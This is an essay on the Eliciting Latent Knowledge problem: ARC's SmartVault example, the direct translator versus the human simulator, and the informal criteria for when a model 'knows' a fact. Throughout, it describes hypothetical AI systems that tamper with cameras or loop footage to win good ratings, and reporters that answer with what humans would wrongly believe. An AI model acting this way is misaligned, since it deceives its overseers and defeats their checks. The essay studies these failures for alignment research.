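# Eliciting Latent Knowledge: Why the Problem Asks What a Model Knows Rather Than What It Believes

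## The ELK problem and the difference between knowing and believing

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that the people overseeing it cannot check. It is a problem in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), which they wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical work on alignment. The document is usually called ARC's report. When ARC announced the report, it said the core difficulty was learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Researchers still use the report's vocabulary. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a paper on preparing language models for stronger oversight than they meet in training, explains the problem using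 the same pair of imagined answering systems that ARC described.

The definition of ELK refers to what a system *knows*, but many later accounts refer to what it *believes*, often with no mention of the change. Philosophers treat knowing and believing as different states, and in some cases whether a system has failed depends on the difference.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues explain ELK with a hypothetical security system called the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has too many sensors and actuators for its owner to run herself, so an AI system operates them. She can watch the room through a camera.

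The central part of that system is the *predictor*. Given the camera footage so far and a sequence of actions the vault might perform, it predicts what the camera will show if the vault performs them. People judge whether the predicted outcomes look good, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A search procedure then picks an action sequence whose forecast this model scores highly. Many possible sequences are far too complicated for a person to follow, but this seems not to matter at first, since the owner can judge the forecast without understanding the plan.

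The trouble is that the search selects for footage in which the diamond looks safe. Keeping the diamond safe is one way to get such footage. Replacing it with a convincing fake is another, and so is tampering with the camera. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), a retelling for lay readers, has the homeliest version: someone tapes a photograph of the diamond to the front of the lens. No thief has to outwit the system for this to happen. The essay points out that the system could hit on doctoring the image by itself, because a doctored image earns the same good rating as a foiled robbery. (The essay imagines a system that learns from rewards, where ARC has a predictor and a search. The temptation is the same.)

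The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think that is sensible but do not want to depend on it, partly because a sufficiently elaborate plan might defeat any set of sensors, and partly because the owner would have to keep improving the sensors as plans got better at defeating them. They would rather ask the predictor whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. A model that accurately forecasts the output of a tampered camera must somehow have taken the tampering into account, so it seems natural to say that the model "knows" about it. Christiano and colleagues use the quotation marks themselves and give informal criteria for when the word applies. They also chose the scenario so that the question would be easy, since it concerns a plain fact about a room. If the owner could get an honest "no", she could reject the plan without learning how the tampering worked.

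### The direct translator and the human simulator

The predictor outputs video, so it cannot answer questions. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a second output, or "head", on the same network that answers questions in ordinary language. It shares the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, but nobody has these for the cases that matter most, because the footage in those cases fools people. The obvious alternative is to train on easier cases. Developers could let a weak AI that tampers only in blatant ways operate the vault, have people label what happened, and hope that the trained reporter also answers the hard questions correctly.

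To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues model the predictor as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, where an arrow means that the probability of one variable depends on the value of another. Given the values of some variables, one can compute probabilities for all the others. The imagined predictor fixes the variables for the footage so far and the proposed actions, computes the joint probabilities of everything else, and reads off the footage to come. If it forecasts a picture of a diamond because a robber is going to tamper with the camera, the tampering must be represented somewhere in those probabilities. The human labellers are imagined to have their own Bayes net, with variables for familiar things like diamonds and robbers. Christiano and colleagues concede that neither real networks nor real people are so tidy, but they want a training method that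 works in the worst case, so a method that fails even in this simplified case doesn't meet their standard.

Training might produce either of two kinds of reporter. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the human net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor instead has variables that record what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches these variables for the diamond, sets the human variable to match, and answers questions from it.

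The *human simulator* takes from the predictor only the footage, the actions and the forecast, and works out what a person would conclude on seeing them. Christiano and colleagues describe the contrast in terms of belief. The direct translator fills in the human's picture with what the human should believe, while the human simulator fills it in with what the human would believe.

Asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, the two reporters answer like this:

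| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label the case reliably? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | Yes |
| A thief takes it after flawless tampering | A diamond | No | Yes | No |

The training data come from the top two rows, where the reporters agree, so the data give both the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce). If the labellers make occasional mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes. More carefully designed data help only partly. A trusted person could devise tricks that fool other people and then label those examples correctly. This would catch a reporter that imitates a naive observer, but not one that imitates an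 exceptionally thorough observer who checks for every trick a human could have thought of. That reporter would still miss tampering that relies on physics no human understands.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result of this kind. It replaces the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which gives whatever answer the evaluator, human or not, would consider true. Suppose the training method does not distinguish between agents that perform optimally in training. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, the method may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, a fully capable agent is certain to be the simulator. The theorem does not cover methods that favour one reporter on other grounds,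 such as its internal workings, and Christiano and colleagues spend much of their effort looking for such grounds.

### Knowledge, belief and credence

Whether it is right to say that the direct translator passes on what the predictor "knows" depends on a few distinctions that philosophers make.

Knowledge is *factive*, meaning that a person can know something only if it is true. Belief has no such condition. The owner who looks at a photograph taped over the camera lens may be entirely convinced that her diamond is safe, but she does not know that it is, because it has been stolen. If she learns of the theft later, she will say that she thought she knew the diamond was safe.

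A true belief is not always knowledge. Someone who picks the right answer by superstition and believes it has a true belief but, on nearly everyone's account, doesn't know the answer. Philosophers have long disputed what else knowledge requires, and Friedl and colleagues note that no philosophical theory of knowledge is universally accepted. Philosophers agree more about whether knowledge requires belief. Most hold that it does, so that nobody can know that the camera is broken without believing it. A minority disagree, citing cases like the nervous examinee who gives the right date while convinced that she is guessing. She seems to have retained the fact but doesn't seem to believe it.

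Belief also comes in degrees. A *credence* is a degree of belief expressed as a probability, such as a forecaster's credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow. On the usual view, knowing that something is true does not come in degrees. A person can know a subject better or worse, but it makes little sense to say they know to degree 0.7 that it will rain. The imagined predictor uses probabilities throughout, so its inner states look more like credences than like knowledge.

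Suppose the predictor receives identical inputs on two occasions and both times assigns a probability of 0.98 to the claim that someone has tampered with the camera. Someone had tampered with it only the first time. The predictor's internal state is the same on both occasions, but it can know about tampering only on the first, because on the second there was none. Even a thorough inspection of the network could not tell the two occasions apart, so one would have to examine the camera itself.

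### What "latent" means

The word "latent" in the problem's name has two readings. A fact may be latent *for the questioner*, meaning she cannot observe it, or latent *for the model*, meaning it is not among the model's inputs and the model has to infer it. Friedl and colleagues, who draw this distinction, count a variable as observable for an agent if the agent has immediate access to it when it makes a decision, and as latent for that agent otherwise. Their example is Neptune. Astronomers had worked out the planet's existence and position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but it stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle found it with a telescope in September 1846. It then became observable for Galle but was still latent for colleagues without a suitable telescope.

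An AI system with an extra sensor would be in Galle's position: the fact is latent for the questioner and observable for the model. Often, though, the fact is latent for both. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that streams its camera and laser-ranging data to a human operator. Both receive the same data, and neither directly observes the shapes of the objects around the drone. But the operator cannot interpret the laser data, so the drone's guesses about those shapes may be much better than hers. Friedl and colleagues also note that Christiano and colleagues never specify whose latents they mean. They choose the questioner's, reasoning that every difficulty in the original discussion arises where the humans cannot observe the fact.

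The SmartVault example fits both readings, because the predictor receives only footage and actions, so the diamond's location is latent for it as well as for the owner. But the second reading matters to the contrast between knowing and believing. Friedl and colleagues assume that an agent is never mistaken about what it observes. It can still be mistaken about what it infers, and then it has a belief without the corresponding knowledge.

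### An honesty problem stated in terms of knowledge

People mostly describe ELK as a problem about honesty. Friedl and colleagues define it as designing a training strategy that yields a capable system "which honestly reports its beliefs". *two challenges for elk*, a post on the Alignment Forum, contrasts a reporter that answers honestly, based on what the AI believes, with one that answers "empathetically", based on what a human observer might think. Other descriptions mix belief with knowledge or don't mention belief. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an introduction by the research group EleutherAI, refers in one sentence to both the beliefs of models and cases where systems "know things that we don't". *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) mentions neither honesty nor belief when it states the aim, which is to find patterns in a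 network's internal activity that "robustly track the true state of the world".

Friedl and colleagues define *honesty* as saying what one believes to be true and *truthfulness* as saying what is true, so a sincere but mistaken speaker is honest without being truthful. Accounts of lying also usually depend on what the speaker believes, though some philosophers hold that a liar must know that what he says is false. On the common definition, then, a problem about honesty should be a problem about belief.

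Christiano and colleagues call the reporter they want "honest", but they list the definition of honesty among the questions they are not trying to answer, and their formal statement of success does not use the word. It requires that the trained model never give an answer which it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer. Their direct translator works from the predictor's picture of the world, whether or not that picture is accurate. They note in passing that when a human's trick fools the AI too, the direct translator will answer incorrectly.

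A predictor that makes such a mistake might believe the diamond is safe when a thief has it. If the reporter answers "no, the diamond is gone", it misreports the predictor's belief, so it is dishonest by the common definition. But its answer is true, and it has withheld no knowledge, because the predictor cannot know something false.

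## How ARC's report decides that a model knows something

An appendix states the ELK problem exactly, without using the diamond example. It starts from what Christiano and colleagues call an *unaligned benchmark*: a model, a loss function, and an optimization algorithm that adjusts the model until the loss is small. The model might predict video, as in the SmartVault, but it might also predict the labels that people give to images, or choose actions in return for a reward. A proposed solution to ELK for a benchmark must include a modified model and a way to train it. The modified model has the same inputs and outputs as the original, but can then also answer a question in natural language. Training it must take about as much computation as training the original.

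The trained model must run in about the same time as the original and get a similar loss when nobody asks it a question. Most importantly, when asked a question Q, it must give an answer A that it "does not unambiguously 'know' is worse than another answer A′".

This requirement is weaker than a demand for true answers. It forbids certain answers and otherwise leaves the model free. If the model has no idea whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, either "yes" or "no" passes, even though one of them is false. The requirement is also comparative. If the owner asks when the thief left and the reporter says "an hour ago", showing a failure only requires showing that the model knew another answer, such as "within the last five minutes", was better, even if it didn't know the exact time. Because of the word "unambiguously", giving A does not count as a failure if reasonable people could dispute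 whether the model knew that A′ was better.

On its own, the requirement would be easy to satisfy with an ignorant model, because its answers couldn't contradict knowledge it lacked. The demand for a similar loss prevents this, at least for facts that help with prediction, because a model that had lost track of tampering would also predict the footage less accurately.

Christiano and colleagues use the same kind of comparison in a proposed training rule. To score an answer A, the rule generates an alternative A′ and gives A a loss of 1 if it is unambiguously worse than A′, and 0 otherwise. This is meant to avoid penalising an honest reporter for arbitrary quirks in the way people answer. But in training a person compares the answers, so the rule cannot penalise a false answer that fools her, whereas the success condition depends on what the model knows, whether or not anyone can see it. They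 also point out that the rule has trouble judging probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room and the reporter had given that a probability of 10%, the outcome hardly settles whether 10% was unambiguously worse than 90%, because unlikely things do happen. They don't regard the difficulty as fundamental, since the reporter could answer about one sampled scenario at a time, and many samples would give an estimate of the probability.

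### Showing that a model knew better

The problem depends on the word "know", which Christiano and colleagues keep in quotation marks and do not define. Instead, they list things to look for when someone argues that a training method has failed.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) structures its research as a game between two imagined players. The *builder* proposes a training method, and the *breaker* describes a possible situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The builder can reply that the situation makes no sense or propose another method. To win, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. ARC later offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for methods that survived all the counterexamples it had so far. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which sets out the contest rules, similarly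 describes failure as giving bad answers to straightforward questions "despite knowing better".

The seven informal criteria spell out the breaker's argument in more detail, and an example makes them easier to follow. Suppose one of the SmartVault's plans switches the camera to a loop of a few seconds of old footage in which the diamond is safe. Sunlight from a high window casts the shadow of a bar on the vault floor. The shadow nearly always moves slightly on a live feed while the owner watches, but nearly always stays still in the loop. The movement is too slight for her to notice whether it is there, though she would understand at once why it matters if someone explained it. The predictor infers from the plan that the recording will be playing, and predicts a still shadow. The owner asks whether the camera is showing live footage, and the reporter answers "yes".

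Here A is "yes" and A′ is "no". The question is about whether the feed is live, the fact that Christiano and colleagues call Z.

### Criteria for the question and its answers

The question must be unambiguously about something "out there" in the real world, which rules out disputes about words. A thief who quickly swaps the diamond for a fake and runs off with the real one has plainly committed a robbery. If someone replaces the diamond's atoms one by one with new carbon atoms over many years, it is much less clear whether a robbery took place, and a reporter that denies it is not clearly wrong. Christiano and colleagues also imagine an AI that has to put a strawberry on a plate and builds one from scratch. They do not expect a correct answer to "is that really a strawberry?", because it is unclear which patterns of atoms count as one. They do expect clear answers if the questioner keeps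 asking how it got there, since an object assembled by a machine has a very different history from a picked fruit.

The meaning must be clear in the relevant training examples as well as on the input in question. If the labellers had used "live" loosely, for any footage that looked normal, the reporter might have learned that meaning. Its "yes" would then correctly answer whether the footage looked normal rather than whether it was live.

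The two answers must also be very different. If they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty about the quantity and any vagueness in its definition. "Live" and "not live" clearly meet this condition. But suppose the owner had asked how far away the thief was, and the predictor could place him only to within fifty metres. An answer of 400 metres when 410 would have been slightly better could not show that the model knew something it had not reported.

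Next, Z must have observable effects that the human approximately understands, though things she does not understand may also affect the observations. This criterion excludes cases where an AI fails to report facts that have no place in the questioner's picture of the world. Christiano and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose brain contains tiny machines. When Alice asks him to pick a number from one to ten, the machines nudge him into saying seven. A human observer expects no explanation of the choice beyond chance, so it is acceptable for an AI to say that it was random. If Alice instead asks for the capital of France and Bob says "Paris", the observer's explanation is that Bob knows the answer and is inclined to give it honestly. If a machine has replaced that part of Bob's brain and is controlling his neurons to produce the word, it is unambiguously wrong to say that he answered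 because he learned it in school.

Sometimes people's concept of something is too crude to determine the right answer. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and an AI that predicts infections using viruses. Christiano and colleagues would never accept a case about miasma as a compelling counterexample, because the overseers' idea of it is not rich enough for unambiguous statements. The vault's owner is in a better position because she knows that a recording can replace a live picture and roughly understands what that does to the picture. She doesn't have to spot the effects in this particular footage, since she would have no need to ask if she always could.

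The criterion about language rules out misunderstanding. The AI must understand everything relevant about how the human uses words, which Christiano and colleagues define by what the AI can do. It can perform tasks that require predicting what people would say about the relevant concepts, including what they would say in hypothetical cases and about how Z affects what they observe. It would also answer Q correctly in cases where the human could work out Z for herself, provided that doing so lowered its loss. A reporter that said "yes" because it did not understand what "live" means would not be concealing anything. Such a misunderstanding cannot explain the human simulator's answers, because imitating a person's answers requires an excellent command of how people use the words in them.

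### Criteria for use in prediction

A model can understand a clear question and still not know the answer. The remaining criteria deal with that possibility, and they all refer to the loss. They are based on the idea that a model learns facts about the world because those facts help it with its training task. A talk on the work of Christiano and colleagues gives the example of a video model, which may infer the positions and velocities of objects because it needs them to predict the next frame.

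First, Z must be relevant to minimising the loss, meaning that if Z had been different, the relative losses of different outputs would have been very different. Whether the feed is live meets this criterion because the best forecast of the shadow depends on it. A serial number on the underside of the pedestal does not meet it if no camera ever shows the number and nothing that happens in the vault depends on it. Working out the number would not reduce the predictor's loss, so a wrong answer about it most likely means that the predictor doesn't know it.

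But a fact can matter to a task even if nothing in the model's computation reflects it. So Christiano and colleagues also require a feature of the computation that is "robustly correlated" with Z. The correlation must be causally responsible for the model achieving a lower loss, meaning that its forecasts are better because the feature goes with the fact. The feature might be a single number inside the network that is high when the camera is going to show a recording, or a complicated pattern spread over thousands of numbers.

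Without the causal requirement, correlations that play no part in the model's predictions would count as knowledge. Suppose that plans for looping a recording happen to have more steps than other plans, and that the network counts steps to manage its own computation. The count would then correlate with tampering, and a researcher who looked inside the network might be able to guess from it whether the feed was live. But if the network doesn't use the count to predict the shadow, the correlation isn't what makes its predictions good, so it gives no reason to say that the model knows about the tampering.

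The direct translator, the reporter that ARC hopes to train, rests on a similar idea. Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor predicts well because its variables have some "real" correspondence to the world, and they suppose the same about the human's variables. Translation then goes from the predictor's variables to reality, and from reality to the human's variables. They admit they have no precise way to specify such a translation, or even to say why one should expect it to exist. The criterion avoids some of that difficulty because it concerns only one feature and one fact.

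Finally, the model must have benefited from the fact on the input in question. Its outputs must get a significantly lower loss in the real world, where A′ is the right answer, than they would in "some kind of counterfactual" where A is the better one, and the benefit must come from the same feature. This rules out cases where the model usually tracks Z but missed it this time, or made a good forecast for an unrelated reason.

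### The still shadow in numbers

An invented example shows how the criteria about the loss fit together. Suppose a looped recording shows a still shadow with probability 0.95 and a live feed shows one with probability 0.05. One plan in ten puts the camera on a loop, so the probability of tampering is 0.1 before anyone looks at a particular plan. The predictor's score is its *log loss*, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened, measured in nats. The loss is zero if the predictor was certain and right, and it grows as the probability it gave to the actual outcome gets smaller. For simplicity, only the forecast of the shadow counts.

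Now compare two predictors. One of them tracks tampering: it works out from each plan whether the recording will be playing, and (again for simplicity) always gets this right. For the plan in the example it gives a still shadow a probability of 0.95. The other ignores tampering and makes the same forecast for every plan. The best it can do is to weight the two possibilities by how common they are:

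0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

For the plan that loops the recording, their losses are as follows:

| Predictor | Probability given to a still shadow | Loss if the shadow is still | Loss if the shadow moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks tampering | 0.95 | 0.05 nats | 3.00 nats |
| Ignores tampering | 0.14 | 1.97 nats | 0.15 nats |

When the shadow is still, as it most likely will be, the predictor that tracks tampering has a loss of about 0.05 nats, and the one that ignores it has a loss of about 1.97. Over many plans of both kinds, the average losses are about 0.20 and 0.40 nats. Tampering is therefore relevant to the task, because tracking it halves the average loss. One might check that the feature causally affects the predictions by disabling it, so that the first predictor has to fall back on 0.14 every time. Its average loss should then double.

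The criterion about the particular input instead holds the forecast fixed and varies the world. In the real world the recording is playing, "no" is the right answer, the shadow is still, and the forecast of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05 nats. Had there been no tampering, "yes" would have been the better answer and the shadow would most likely have moved, giving the same forecast a loss of about 3.00 nats. The predictor did far better than it would have on a live feed, and it did so because the feature for tampering led it to expect a still shadow. It makes sense to say that it knew the feed was not live.

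The comparison is reversed for the predictor that ignores tampering. Its loss is 1.97 nats in the real world and would have been only 0.15 if the feed had been live and the shadow had moved. If its reporter tells the owner that the feed is live, the answer is false and could lead her to approve a disastrous plan. But by Christiano and colleagues' standard, this is not a failure to elicit knowledge, because the model did not know the answer was false.

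The phrase "some kind of counterfactual" is somewhat loose because it does not settle what else changes along with Z. Even in the loop, the shadow has a one in twenty chance of moving, and if it does, the predictor that tracks tampering loses 3.00 nats in the real world. It would be odd to conclude from that bad luck that the predictor hadn't known about the recording, so averaging over what the shadow might do seems the more sensible reading. The forecast of 0.95 then has an expected loss of about 0.20 nats if the recording is playing and 2.85 if the feed is live, and the comparison no longer depends on what the shadow happens to do.

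### Criteria without a definition

All seven criteria hold for the first predictor and its reporter, provided the labellers used "live" consistently and the reporter understands the word. Christiano and colleagues would therefore treat the case as compelling evidence against the method that trained that reporter. But they say they have no formal definition of knowledge, and don't know how to define the criteria, or test whether they hold, in an arbitrary situation.

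ARC also says twice that it is not offering the criteria as necessary conditions for knowledge, so a model may know things that fail to meet one of them. But its example is a breaker's counterexample that satisfies every criterion even though, intuitively, the model did not really know that A′ was better. Such a case would show that the criteria are not sufficient. ARC presumably means to disclaim both necessity and sufficiency, which fits how it uses the list. If a breaker produced a case like this, the builder would try to argue convincingly that the model hadn't known, and people would have to decide who was right. There are several such cases, and they need separate treatment.

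Whether a model knew something is therefore ultimately a human judgment. Christiano and colleagues call this unsatisfying, but they do not expect a formal definition of the problem until someone has solved it. The Alignment Research Center judged its contest the same way, warning entrants that the rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its own discretion.

How much the lack of a definition matters depends on how hard it is to judge whether a model knows something. Christiano and colleagues say this has been easy so far, because existing methods fail in cases where nobody would seriously doubt that the model knew better. They expect research on the problem to have made a lot of progress by the time people can reasonably argue about whether an AI "really" knew. That is a fair defence of working without a definition for now, but it helps less if someone wants to certify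 that a method has succeeded, because the disputed cases would still need settling even if there were no clear failures.

The cases can be precise even though the criteria are informal. Christiano and colleagues compare a vague counterexample to a proof that a mathematician leaves informal because she expects she could formalise it if necessary. They make one example unusually precise by setting it in the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. In this example the grid is the whole world. The predictor has learned the rules and keeps a probability distribution over possible histories of the individual cells. The people in this world can observe only the total number of live cells in large blocks. They infer objects, such as one that moves diagonally, from changes in these totals, without knowing that each object is a particular pattern of cells.

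Suppose people ask how likely it is that an object is at a certain place at a certain time. The intended reporter finds the corresponding pattern of cells and adds up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern is there at that time. The human simulator works out which totals people would see and reports what they would conclude from them. We can tell which reporter passes on the predictor's information without having to interpret a messy network. The example defines the right translation exactly, but it doesn't settle when a probability in the predictor's distribution amounts to knowledge.

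### Where truth comes in

Knowledge must be true, and the criteria meet this requirement. A feature that is robustly correlated with tampering can still sometimes be wrong. But the losses on the particular input are compared on the assumption that A′ is the right answer in the real world, so a mistaken model cannot pass this test.

A false alarm shows this. Suppose the predictor is imperfect and expects the recording to be playing when the plan leaves the camera alone. It forecasts a still shadow with probability 0.95, as before. Most likely the shadow moves, and its loss is 3.00 nats. One time in twenty, the shadow stays still on the live feed, and its loss is only 0.05 nats. Even then, the forecast does not meet the criterion, because the feed is live and "yes" is the right answer.

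The criteria don't mention belief, assertion or an intention to mislead, and these omissions matter as much as what the criteria include when comparing knowledge with belief. The model doesn't have to regard Z as true or give it a probability above some threshold, although a predictor with a feature of this kind will often do something that looks similar. It "produces" or "provides" an answer, whether or not that amounts to vouching for anything. The closest the criteria come to a mental state is the AI's understanding of language, and Christiano and colleagues explain even that largely as an ability to predict what people will say and to answer questions correctly.

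Under the seven criteria, the predictor and the reporter also count as a single model. In the vault example, the feature that tracks tampering is in the predictor, which forecasts the footage. A reporter that is a human simulator never uses that feature directly, so it can give a wrong answer without ever representing that the answer is wrong. The model as a whole still knew about the tampering by these criteria, because the predictor had used the recording to predict the shadow.

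## Why the report asks for knowledge and not belief

Christiano and colleagues use the word "know" from their opening paragraphs and later describe when it applies, but they never argue that overseers should ask for a model's knowledge instead of its beliefs. Some of their reasons for posing the problem as they do bear on the choice of word. Other reasons fit the problem well, but Christiano and colleagues don't state them.

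### The stated reasons

Eliciting Latent Knowledge asks what a model knows partly because its questions are about "objective properties of the outside world", such as whether the camera is showing what is happening in the room. Christiano and colleagues distinguish these from questions about the AI's aims or honesty. An owner who learns that the camera is not showing what is happening can act on that answer without understanding "anything else about the AI's mental state".

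"Do you believe the diamond is safe?" and "Do you know whether the diamond is safe?" are both questions about the AI, so a reason to avoid such questions applies equally to belief and knowledge. The owner only asks whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The AI's state of mind comes up only when researchers have to judge whether a wrong answer was a failure to report something.

Another reason is the order in which the report takes up problems. Christiano and colleagues set aside several, including the complexity of human values, the meaning of "agency", and the definition of "honesty" or of really "understanding" what a model is doing. They expect some of these to come up again in work on ELK, but they think it is much harder to solve such a problem, or even to predict what one would want from a solution, before a concrete situation calls for one. Though they don't say so, leaving honesty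 undefined also removes the most obvious way for belief to enter the problem, since the usual definitions of honesty refer to what the speaker believes.

They also see an advantage in limiting their method to cases where the model obviously knew better, because this avoids "thorny philosophical questions about the nature of knowledge". Christiano similarly argued in a talk on ELK that eliciting knowledge would achieve much of what safe deployment requires, even if it worked only where there is little doubt about what the model knows.

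However, sticking to clear cases doesn't favour knowledge over belief. If a predictor correctly expects a fake diamond and uses that to forecast the footage, anyone willing to say that it knows about the fake would probably also say it believes the diamond is fake. The breaker doesn't need cases where the model is wrong, which is where only "believes" would fit.

### Narrow elicitation

The report's last reason is that the AI has to answer only a limited range of questions. Christiano and colleagues call this *narrow* elicitation. The question must already mean something to the person asking it, and the right answer must be unambiguous to anyone who understood what was happening. The AI doesn't have to teach people new concepts or settle borderline cases. It also doesn't have to report important events that are so far beyond human understanding that nobody could ask about them.

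Christiano and colleagues mainly want to learn why things look fine on camera. The ordinary explanation is that the AI kept people safe, they went on living normal lives, and working sensors recorded them. But the camera might be pointing at a moving picture, automata built to look human, or actors trained to seem happy. Any of these could produce the same footage, but only if someone deliberately made it look right. The AI doesn't have to describe what that person did. The researchers would even accept "it just happened by chance", provided the AI doesn't give the ordinary explanation when it is false.

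Eliciting Latent Knowledge uses the example of the ship of Theseus, the old puzzle about a ship whose parts people replace one at a time until none of the originals is left. In the report's main version of the puzzle, an AI describes the world in terms of constantly changing physical fields and has no concept of a lasting solid object. Someone asks it whether her chair is the one she sat in a minute earlier. The right answer is yes, because people explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05 by saying it is the same chair.

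Now suppose someone secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for one chosen to look identical. It would be plainly wrong to answer that it is the same chair and looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If the culprit instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people could argue about whether it is still the "same" chair, but it would still be wrong to say that nothing happened to it. An old ship that has been repaired over many years looks the same for a different reason, because the people repairing it tend to choose similar parts. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to tell these explanations apart, and don't much mind whether it calls the ship the same one.

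The miasma example is harder, because the overseers' idea of bad air is too crude for any answer to count as a clear failure. Christiano and colleagues would still like the AI to say that miasma was present if ten people fall ill after a party and miasma is the only explanation the overseers have for such a pattern. Something real causes patterns like this, and "miasma" is the overseers' word for it. But if a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, the AI should not blame miasma, even though the overseers might, because the poisoning produced the same pattern only by coincidence.

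An answer of this kind isn't a straightforward report of belief. A doctor asked about the party might honestly reply that miasma doesn't exist. The AI in the example has the doctor's theory of disease, but the intended answer is still "yes", because it depends on what the overseers' word refers to in the world. Calling that answer the AI's belief about miasma takes some interpretation. It is easier to say that the AI uses what it has worked out about the infection to answer a question in the overseers' terms.

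Christiano and colleagues think narrow answers may be enough for safety. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions about what they want to their future selves. If it becomes unclear whether people are alive or healthy, something has already gone wrong.

Christiano and colleagues admit that restricting the problem to narrow elicitation has a drawback. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years after seeing it a viewer decides to devote his life to making them. The viewer can look back over those years without noticing anything wrong, and narrow elicitation would not alert him. They hope to deal with such cases separately, by comparing him with the versions of himself who would have seen other advertisements, nearly all of whom would think badly of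 a future full of paperclips.

### The word "belief" in the report and after it

The report does not strictly separate "knows" from "believes". In the miasma example the AI "believes" that viruses cause flu, and Christiano and colleagues add that it need not explain its "beliefs about miasma". They also worry that as language models improve, it will become less clear whether the models are using words "to directly explain their own beliefs" or only predicting what a human would say. Elsewhere they say that researchers who study the inner workings of networks might hope to read off what a network knows, and in the next sentence they imagine finding a single neuron that represents the model's "beliefs" about whether there is a diamond in the room. They put "beliefs" in quotation marks there too, and nothing suggests that they mean a different state from knowledge.

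Others use the two words just as loosely. EleutherAI's project page uses both when it states the problem, then describes the most common approach as asking a model what it "thinks" and the ideal as eliciting its knowledge directly. An index of posts on ELK includes a June 2022 proposal to make the reporter care about the predictor's beliefs. Friedl and colleagues went further in 2026 and included belief in the definition of the problem.

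### Christiano's earlier work on beliefs

Before he worked on ELK, Christiano usually described what a computation had worked out as its beliefs. In *Towards formalizing universality*, published by mid-January 2019, he tried to define when a question-answering system is better informed than any sufficiently simple computation, a property he called *ascription universality*. We can learn what the question-answering system believes by asking it. For the other computation, Christiano allowed any reasonable way of ascribing beliefs.

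One way is to assume that a chess program is trying to win and work out what it must believe about the position to choose the move it did. Another is to look at how a program's output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 when given 113327, and would have output 0 if that number had not been prime, one might conclude that the program "knows" the number is prime. Christiano used quotation marks here as well. The procedure resembles the later criteria for knowledge, which also depend on what would have happened if the fact had been different.

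He then needed a way to compare two sets of beliefs. He considered comparing the two parties' "knowledge" instead, but wrote that "I have no idea how to define knowledge or justified belief". He was therefore "reduced to working directly with sets of beliefs". It would be too much to require that one party be more accurate about everything, because even someone who learns a true fact will almost certainly change her mind in the wrong direction about some things. So Christiano defined the comparison from the point of view of a third party. Write 𝔼 for this observer's expectations and 𝔼¹ and 𝔼² for those of the two parties. Then 𝔼¹ *dominates* 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple property Φ of the two sets of beliefs:

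𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ(𝔼¹, 𝔼²)]

One party's beliefs dominate another's if, whatever the observer learns about the two sets of beliefs, her estimate of X equals her estimate of what the first party expects X to be. If she hears that the first party puts the chance of tampering at 0.3 and the second puts it at 0.8, she should put it at about 0.3. A system is universal if its stated beliefs dominate every set of beliefs that someone could reasonably ascribe to the computation.

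This definition doesn't require any particular belief to be true. It depends on whom the observer trusts, which Christiano regarded as a defect. He thought a better definition would probably address justified belief directly, but noted that philosophers had worked on very similar problems at length without making the kind of progress he needed.

The definition also doesn't require computations to have beliefs in any deep sense. When a reader questioned this, a reply that appears to be Christiano's denied assuming that there is a fact about what a system believes. One could even say that an addition program has beliefs about which operations will please God. Such arbitrary beliefs aren't a problem for the definition because they are easy to dominate. A computation is hard to dominate only because it can do "actual work that causes its beliefs to be accurate". This is close to the later requirement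 that a correlation between a feature and a fact cause a model's better predictions.

*Nuances with ascription universality* (Hubinger, 2019) also uses the language of belief. It describes ascription universality as a formal version of transparency or honesty, in which a system's "explicit beliefs" contain as much information as any other beliefs one might ascribe to it.

The wording had begun to change by June 2020. In *Inaccessible Information*, Christiano (2020) imagined a model that predicts what Alice will say next. The model may "know" many facts that he can't easily access, such as what Alice is thinking, because it uses a detailed representation of her thoughts to make its predictions. This is very close to what ELK calls latent knowledge. But he still used the older word when he asked whether a model trained to answer questions about such facts would learn to articulate what it "believes"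 or to answer strategically. ARC's report, published eighteen months later, used "knowledge" in its title.

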